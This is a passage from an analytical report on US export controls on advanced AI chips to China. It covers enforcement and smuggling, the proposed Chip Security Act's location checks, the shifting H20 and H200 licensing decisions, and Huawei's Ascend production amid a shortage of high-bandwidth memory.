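Kessler also reported that fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the largest ones he listed had nothing to do with AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence Design Systems had to pay $95 million over chip design software. Both are established American companies with reputations to protect and money to pay fines, unlike a shell company in a third country. Criminal cases matter more for smugglers, and the Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The most serious charge in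 the Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison, though one of the three defendants was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

By law, BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that this is too little to deter violations, and compared it with the $1.2 million allowed for each unlawful arms export. That comparison is not very helpful for AI servers, because eight H100s alone cost about $272,000. Twice the value of one server is therefore already more than $374,000, and a large shipment can bring a fine far above $1.2 million.

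BIS would probably deter more smuggling by catching more of it than by raising the maximum fine, which is 200 per cent of the value of the goods. A smuggler who sells at one and a half to two times the purchase price earns 50 to 100 per cent of the value of the goods, before costs. If one shipment in four led to the maximum fine, fines would average 50 per cent of the value of each shipment, just enough to cancel the lower profit. Epoch AI's median estimate is that one-quarter of smuggling becomes publicly known, and much of that never leads to a fine.

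In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. An order like those in the Supermicro case, from a little-known company in Southeast Asia, would now need approval before shipping. But the rule also sends thousands of legitimate orders to a licensing office that is already short of staff, and smugglers can move to countries that are not on the list.

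### Making a chip prove where it is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect when exported AI chips are diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among them.

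That choice would largely decide whether the law worked. In the Supermicro case, the buyer allegedly signed false statements and prepared a warehouse for the inspectors. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections and argues that announced visits give a company time to move whatever it wants to hide.

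A signal is harder to fake if it relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying or relaying the signal only makes the chip look further away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and keep the key in Malaysia.

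The weak point of this method is that it can't show why a chip doesn't respond. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the outside network and still train models on it, but a chip that has been in a box for two months doesn't respond either. A slow connection can also make an honest owner's chip look too far away. Dunlap, a former BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that companies would face many such false alarms, and that BIS would have to investigate each one. He preferred better paperwork and more checks on end users, but the alleged Supermicro scheme was designed to defeat those methods. Still, false alarms would be a real burden for the 299 people investigating them. A practical rule might give owners a deadline for installing their chips and send inspectors only to those whose chips didn't respond after it.

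The industry has publicly questioned whether any of this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, but Huang told the Senate three weeks later that the company had already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which helps to locate its chips. That makes it difficult to call the idea infeasible, although a tool that honest customers use willingly does not have to withstand tampering by smugglers.

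Like the MATCH Act, the bill is waiting to pass as part of the annual defence act. Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December 2026, the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until December 2027. It would cover only chips exported from then on, not those already in China.

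## 2025 to 2026: sales to China banned, allowed and bargained over

The US government repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China could buy. Between January 2025 and January 2026, it introduced and then dropped a worldwide licensing system, stopped and then resumed sales of Nvidia's H20, refused to allow sales of the more powerful B30A, and approved the H200. By late 2026, the Chinese government was keeping out most of the chips that Washington had approved.

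### A ceiling for everyone else

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, on terms that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies could import freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred. The remaining countries, among them Poland, Switzerland, India and Malaysia, could each import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million by the end of 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. Small orders did not count towards the ceiling, and companies that met security standards could exceed it.

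These ceilings would have made large-scale diversion harder to hide. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 chips, more than two countries' ceilings combined, even if each chip was no better than an H100. But the ceilings offended friendly governments and split the European Union into favoured and unfavoured members. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, citing the burden on American firms and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. BIS did not require licences for chips bound for the main transit countries in Southeast Asia until November 2026, eighteen months later.

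### The H20 and the magnets

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the 2023 rule had limited. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and lost another $2.5 billion in sales, according to The Decoder. It also wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and orders. Nvidia forecast revenue of $45 billion for the following quarter and put the lost H20 sales at about $8 billion, so the ban cut its potential revenue by roughly 15 per cent.

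On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China imposed an export control of its own, requiring licences to export seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. China makes about nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. A magnet embargo works much faster than a chip embargo, because a car factory uses up its magnets in weeks while installed chips keep computing for years. Ford had to close a plant in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

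Washington retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July after China agreed to allow magnet exports. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences to sell the H20 to China. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said openly that the chip was part of the magnet deal. He added that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

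The same thing happened again that autumn, on a larger scale. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, which would have closed a gap that unlisted subsidiaries had used for years. Ten days later Beijing claimed control over foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. This was China's version of the foreign direct product rule, and it required special review for logic chips at 14 nanometres and below. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. China's rule had mostly not taken effect, and China kept the April licensing system, which it could use to restrict supplies again.

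### Half a chip at half the price

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20s sold to China. The deal was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Trump also said he might allow sales of a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 per cent.

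Nvidia's proposed B30A would have had one logic die and four stacks of HBM, compared with two dies and eight stacks in its B300. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the B30A at more than 12 times the H20's processing power. The B30A would have offered half the B300's performance for about half the price, so a buyer could have ordered twice as many and been at little disadvantage. The study estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than an equivalent one of B300s. Limiting each chip's performance achieves little if the price falls in proportion and nobody limits the number of chips.

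Trump declined to approve the B30A and on 8 December approved the H200 instead. The H200 has about half the B30A's arithmetic performance but, as McGuire points out, 20 per cent more memory bandwidth. It also contains a type of HBM that the United States will not let China buy separately.

BIS set out the conditions in January 2026. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds that China may not receive more than half the number of chips sold in the United States. The testing also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff, because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and the chips have to enter the United States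 before going to China. Formally, the tariff is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

### From 3.4 million requests to a few tens of thousands of chips

Nvidia received its first licence in February, for a small number of chips. By May BIS had cleared sales to more than 10 Chinese companies, but MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) noted that Beijing had not approved the imports. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the number shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

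Deliveries picked up a little after that. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's planning ministry examined every purchase separately and wanted buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. In November AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there. Each draws up to 700 watts, so running them all would take up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Tom's Hardware doubts that Hong Kong can supply that much power.

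H200s for China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). They brought in $2.4 billion in the next quarter, and then Nvidia stopped shipping them without giving a reason, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. At around $27,000 a chip, the revenue from the two quarters amounts to at most 122,000 chips.

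| Stage | AI chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million | Licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Approved by BIS | More than 879,000 | The same records |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Sold | At most about 122,000 | Nvidia's revenue at $27,000 a chip |
| Delivered to the mainland | Perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 | About 10,000 for each of several companies, plus small indirect shipments |

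The first two figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). There are about five times as many chips in Hong Kong as have been sold, so Nvidia or its partners probably still own most of them. Even the top of the range for the mainland is less than a quarter of the computing power that China bought legally as H20s, and about a thirteenth of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

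### Why Beijing refused chips its companies wanted

Beijing's reluctance began with the H20. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged tracking and shut-off functions in the chip. By October regulators had barred purchases of the H20 and of a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D.

McGuire considered the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". China was so short of computing power that any American chip would help, so he thought Beijing was holding out for a better one, unless it had misjudged its own shortage. Trump's approval of the H200 within a few months supports his view.

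The other explanation is that Beijing wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers and did not want its AI companies to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. The Institute for Progress considered both explanations in 2025 and expected the restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink, because Chinese factories could not meet demand.

Events in 2026 suggest that Beijing was refusing US chips more to protect Chinese chipmakers than to bargain for better chips. It turned away most of the H200s it was offered, even though each has six times the H20's processing power and the price of an eight-chip H200 server in China tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, fewer than 200,000 in all, but should give priority to Chinese chips for running finished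 models. That allows imports for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, and reserves the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. Beijing may also have been bargaining for Blackwells, but if so it was giving up a lot of computing power to do it.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which need no licence, for over $35 billion. If each card stays below the general TPP limit of 4,800, the order comes to at most 910,000 H100e. If China lets the order in, that will be hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting Huawei.

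### Dependence or shortage

Jensen Huang has long argued that export controls encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reports. Much of Nvidia's strength lies in its software, which developers around the world know and build on. If Chinese developers cannot get Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's, and Huawei will have the income and the software to compete abroad. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when Trump approved the H200, similarly wanted to sell China chips that were behind the best American ones but good enough to take business from Huawei. In May 2026 Huang said Nvidia had conceded the Chinese market and that Huawei was doing well, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026).

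McGuire and the Institute for Progress reply that Huawei's problem is supply. The institute estimated that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic dies, after adjusting for quality. If 60 per cent of American designers' dies work and only 12.5 per cent of Huawei's do, the advantage grows to about 175 times. An Nvidia chip sold to China would therefore meet demand that Huawei cannot, and Huawei would not lose a sale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the most capable AI systems will need millions of chips and that only well-enforced controls can stop China from getting them. In January 2026 he compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Like Huang, he has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies.

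The licence applications support the critics' argument about supply. Counted as H200s, the 3.4 million chips requested have about six times the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. Some requests may overlap, and buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for too much. But even if only a third of the demand was real, Huawei could not have met it, and it would have sold everything it made with or without Nvidia in the market.

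Nvidia would have to sell enough chips to end the shortage before it could take customers from Huawei. Smaller sales would leave Huawei's order book full, while sales that large would give China most of the computing power that the controls are meant to deny. Even then, Beijing could order its companies to buy from Huawei. Huang's point about software is stronger, since programmers' habits can change even while chips are scarce. Yet the Institute for Progress found that Chinese companies still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips after three years of controls. This may not last once they have large numbers of Huawei chips.

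### Three million H200s

McGuire's best-known estimate is that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. His high scenario has Huawei making a million Ascend 910Cs and a million Ascend 950s in 2026, then four million 950s in 2027. A 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and a 950, which performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, to about half of one. Huawei's output would therefore equal about 1.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.0 million in 2027, and half as much in his median scenario. An H200 has the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so three million of them would exceed either year's output, and the estimate holds on his assumptions.

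The assumption that China would get three million chips proved wrong. BIS approved fewer than a third as many, and Beijing let in only a small part of those.

The Institute for Progress's model shows how much the number matters. It assumes that American companies get three quarters of the American-designed chips that do not go to China. The American lead in new computing power for 2026 is then

lead = 0.75 × (N − C) / (C + D)

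where N is the output of American-designed chips, C the part that reaches China, and D China's own output. The institute measures them in B300s, with N at 6.89 million and D at 167,000. If no American-designed chips reach China, the lead is 0.75 × 6.89 / 0.167 = 31 times. Smuggling 4 per cent of the chips cuts it to about 11. An H200 is worth a little over a quarter of a B300, which allows the same calculation for H200 sales.

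| American-designed chips reaching China in 2026 | American lead |
|---|---|
| None | 31 times |
| Smuggled chips only | 11.2 times |
| Smuggled chips and 50,000 H200s | 10.9 times |
| Smuggled chips and the 879,000 approved | 7.1 times |
| Smuggled chips and 3 million H200s | 3.5 times |

The lead falls quickly because China's own output is small. If that output, D, were three times as large, the US lead would be 6.4 times with smuggling but no legal sales, and the 879,000 approved chips would reduce it to 4.7. Legal sales therefore matter most while China's factories produce little, which is also when Beijing has the most to gain from accepting them. The model leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

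### Who was holding the line

Charging a tariff on chip sales exempted from the ban gives the government a financial reason to approve more of them. The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in up to $600 million, about five times BIS's annual enforcement budget. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that BIS had approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, although the Department of War lists both as Chinese military companies. The committee also found that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as middlemen.

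Nvidia hardly needed the money by then. Licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for the quarter to 25 October. The H20 alone had brought in about 10 per cent of revenue in early 2025, when the US government banned it. But the 2 per cent reflects what Beijing would accept, so Nvidia may still have had reason to lobby for sales it hoped to win back.

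Much of the resistance came from Trump's own party. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in his first term, told Congress that the H200 sales were a "wrong path" (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a bill that would give two congressional committees 30 days to review chip licences and possibly block them. Sacks opposed the bill (Reuters, *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*, 2026), but Mast's committee approved it 42 to 2 in January (Roll Call, 2026).

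China can put the same pressure on US allies, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

The controls on chipmaking machines survived this bargaining, but those on finished chips did not. Part of the reason may be that a chip sale is easy to offer, because it takes one signature and brings in money within months. A sale can also be hard to reverse. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong stayed there after Nvidia's halt in November, and if Beijing admits them, they will add more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025.

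## 2026: Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Beijing turned away most of the H200s, which left its AI companies more dependent on Huawei in the same year that Huawei was running out of foreign dies and memory. Huawei designed its main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, to rely much more on what Chinese factories could supply.

### One pair of dies, two chips

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which differ in their memory. Both contain the same two logic dies and perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100.

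The 950's dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, compared with 665 in the 910C, because SMIC loses too many large dies to defects. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer of 950s provides about 13 H100e, while a wafer of 910Cs provides only five. By accepting a third less arithmetic performance per chip, Huawei more than doubled the computing power it gets from each wafer. The 950 uses SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have more defects, but more defects would reduce the yield of larger dies even further.

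The two versions suit different stages of running a language model. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can fetch each parameter from memory once and apply it to every token. In the next stage, decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the parameters again for each token. Prefill therefore needs mostly arithmetic, while decode needs mostly memory bandwidth.

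A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters fills 70 gigabytes and needs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, to process each token. At peak speed, both versions of the chip need 1.4 seconds to process a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and fetching the parameters takes less than 0.05 seconds on either. When the model writes an answer for a single user, the 950PR's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second limits it to 23 tokens a second, while the 950DT's 4 terabytes a second allows 57.

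In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Huawei made two versions because of these different needs, and called the 950PR's memory Huawei's own low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably not HBM. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR also has the same 128 gigabytes as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, which would fit LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones. In early 2026, CXMT was already making plenty of LPDDR but could make very little HBM. If the 950PR uses LPDDR, Huawei could sell hundreds of thousands of them and save its HBM for the 950DT.

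| Chip | Release | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 144 or 96 | 4 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 1 | About 250 | 8 or more |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 1 | Not published | Not published |
| 970 | 2028 | 4,000 | 2 | Not published | 14.4 |
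| 980 | 2029 | About 8,000 | 4 | Not published | Not published |

According to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026), Huawei moved up the 960DT's schedule by three quarters in September 2026. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to have 17.5 times the 4-bit performance of Huawei's in 2027. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio will be about nine to one.

An earlier release adds less to Huawei's total output. The 960DT performs about 8 trillion operations a second per gigabyte of memory, while the 950DT performs 7 trillion in its larger version and 10 trillion in its smaller one. If memory limits production, Huawei gets about the same computing power from its memory supply whichever chip it builds. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand.

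### Memory for 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Epoch worked out how many chips each source of memory could equip.

| Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 950PRs | 380,000 |
| What was left of the foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 910Cs | 330,000 |
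| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 950DTs | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 950DTs | 40,000 |

These add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000. By the same estimate, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei will therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4 per cent as much computing power. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, that share rises to at most 6 per cent.

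The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This supports Epoch AI's total less than it seems to, because half of that total comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

More than 40 per cent of the computing power depends on foreign memory, most of it from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. To replace it, Huawei needs Chinese HBM, which is hard to make. The manufacturer thins DRAM dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre, runs copper connections vertically through them, then stacks and bonds them. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 97 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 69 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-layer stacks, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's first 950DTs have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of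 144.

By late August CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a type of HBM that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial stage, and says mass production could follow in 2027. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

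That casts doubt on the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. At four stacks each, they would need nearly a million stacks, which would amount to volume production. Without those chips, Huawei's output for 2026 would be about 760,000 H100e.

### What Chinese HBM alone would allow

Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make if it had no HBM except what CXMT and XMC produce:

1. CXMT starts 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are SemiAnalysis's estimates. XMC adds a tenth as much.
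2. A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. The chips of 2026 therefore contain memory that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when its output was still small. Allowing for the gradual growth and the delay cuts the estimate for 2026 to a quarter.
3. Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65 per cent in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others want it for their own AI chips. It gets all of XMC's.
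4. The memory Huawei receives, divided by the amount in each chip, gives the number of chips.

On these assumptions Huawei would make about 120,000 H100e in 2026 and nearly a million in 2028. Nvidia's output would grow to almost 100 million, so Huawei's would stay at around 1 per cent of it or less. Even on the highest estimate for Huawei and the lowest for Nvidia, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's.

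The 1 per cent figure excludes the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. Including that chip, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100e in 2026 without foreign memory, equal to 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips would not use HBM. But Huawei has since announced a 960PR, which suggests that it will keep using cheaper memory for prefill.

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors:

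gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 nearly all of the gap comes from the shortage of memory. By 2028 CXMT and XMC should be making much more memory, but each gigabyte will support less computing power in Huawei's chips than in Nvidia's, because SMIC's transistors are only half as dense and Nvidia can put more silicon in a package. Huawei could pair each gigabyte with more logic, but then SMIC would have to supply more dies.

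The estimate for 2028 depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, its main chip that year, which it has not yet decided. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If Nvidia chose a terabyte, the same supply of memory would equip only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead in compute would shrink from about 100 times to about 25 times.

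Huawei's output is closer to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic when a model is writing answers. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's chips would have as much bandwidth as 300,000 H100s in 2026, or 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's output, and as much as 2.8 million H100s in 2028, or 3.2 per cent. All 1.5 million chips expected for 2026, including those with foreign memory, would have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s. That is between 5 and 6 per cent of Nvidia's output, compared with less than 4 per cent for arithmetic.

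### Four thousand dollars a unit

The shortage has driven up the price of smuggled memory. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to a report by The Information relayed in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves.

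Under the American controls on HBM, officials judge a finished chip package by its processor, not by the memory attached to it, and the smugglers exploit this gap. One smuggler runs a firm that designs processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to these processors and ship the packages legally to Hong Kong. Couriers then take them across the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops heat the packages until they can lift off the memory, though many stacks crack or warp.

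The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Patel and colleagues had thought an earlier trade of this kind was over, in which the memory was attached to non-functional chips.

Epoch AI's figures for smuggled memory, which it calls highly speculative, also depend on the price. Epoch assumed that the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors came from smuggling, and divided it by $15 a gigabyte. That is $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, which fits the broker's account of the price a year ago. If the distributors have since raised their prices, the same revenue means fewer stacks. But middlemen inside China may have taken the increase instead.

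Huawei has passed some of the cost on to its customers. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier. The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and that of the 910C from 90,000 to more than 110,000. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival in AI chips, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent.

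The 950DT costs three times as much as the 950PR, although they use the same logic dies. If the broker's price is for one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000 on the black market, more than 40% of the card's price. HBM is scarce everywhere, so export controls explain only part of its high price. But Reuters' sources said that Chinese buyers typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere do.

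At these prices Huawei's chip is a poor substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI had assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which gave the B300 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,255, the B300 offers more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice as much bandwidth. Huawei's price rises therefore make smuggling Nvidia's chips more attractive, since even a B300 smuggled in at twice the normal price would offer three times as much arithmetic per dollar as a 950DT.

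Smuggled memory could not raise Huawei's output to Nvidia's level. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, its output would rise to 11 million H100e, about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI already considers implausible, and more than $400 billion at $4,000 for a 24-gigabyte stack.

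Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will present a design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip conference. The conference's draft programme lists the paper, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The memory has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. Bandwidth is the number of connections times the speed of each, so 4,096 connections at 4 gigabits a second carry as much as 2,048 at 8 gigabits, about 2 terabytes a second. The extra connections could let a company whose circuits are slower than Samsung's match HBM4's bandwidth.

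The design joins five layers of silicon by bonding whole wafers. It will probably hold less data than an ordinary stack, which has eight or twelve layers. The factory also can't discard bad dies before bonding, so if 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 per cent of the stacks will. A conference paper is good evidence that Huawei's engineers understand the problem, but it does not show who will make the memory or how much. Downing notes that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it already ships.

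### Linking more chips together

Huawei already sells its systems of linked chips in large numbers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems of linked 910Cs. If all were full CloudMatrix systems of 384 chips, they would hold more than 384,000 chips, equal to over half the 910Cs Huawei made in 2025.

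Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for 2026, with 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. He said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 system and 6.7 times the computing power. By Huawei's figures, one Nvidia processor has the computing power of eight or nine Ascends, and Nvidia counts each die in the NVL144 as a processor.

All 384 chips in a CloudMatrix can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with the 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD, which Epoch AI describes as eight pods of 1,024 chips, each made up of 16 racks of 64. Data for a distant chip has to cross links that many other chips share. Huawei advertises about 1 terabyte a second per chip in each direction, but that is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and less may reach the other end. Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth between the two halves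 of a SuperPoD, so outsiders can't tell how much the shared links slow it down.

Such a system suits many recent models, which consist of hundreds of "experts", small networks of which only a few process each token. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to store and compute. The messages between chips are very short, so their number matters more than the bandwidth of the links. Other jobs move large amounts of data between distant chips and would lose more time waiting for it.

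Huawei has so far delivered less than it announced. The SuperPoD it showed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026), and *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives that as the maximum for this generation. Xu had promised 15,488 chips for the next SuperPoD, but it will have 4,096. Huawei has not explained the change. A system of 1,024 chips avoids the top layer of switches, so the full size may have proved too difficult, or customers may not have wanted it.

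The new system turns electrical signals into light a few centimetres from each chip, using 5,500 optical units in place of 48,000 separate modules. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip, and doubles the time between failures.

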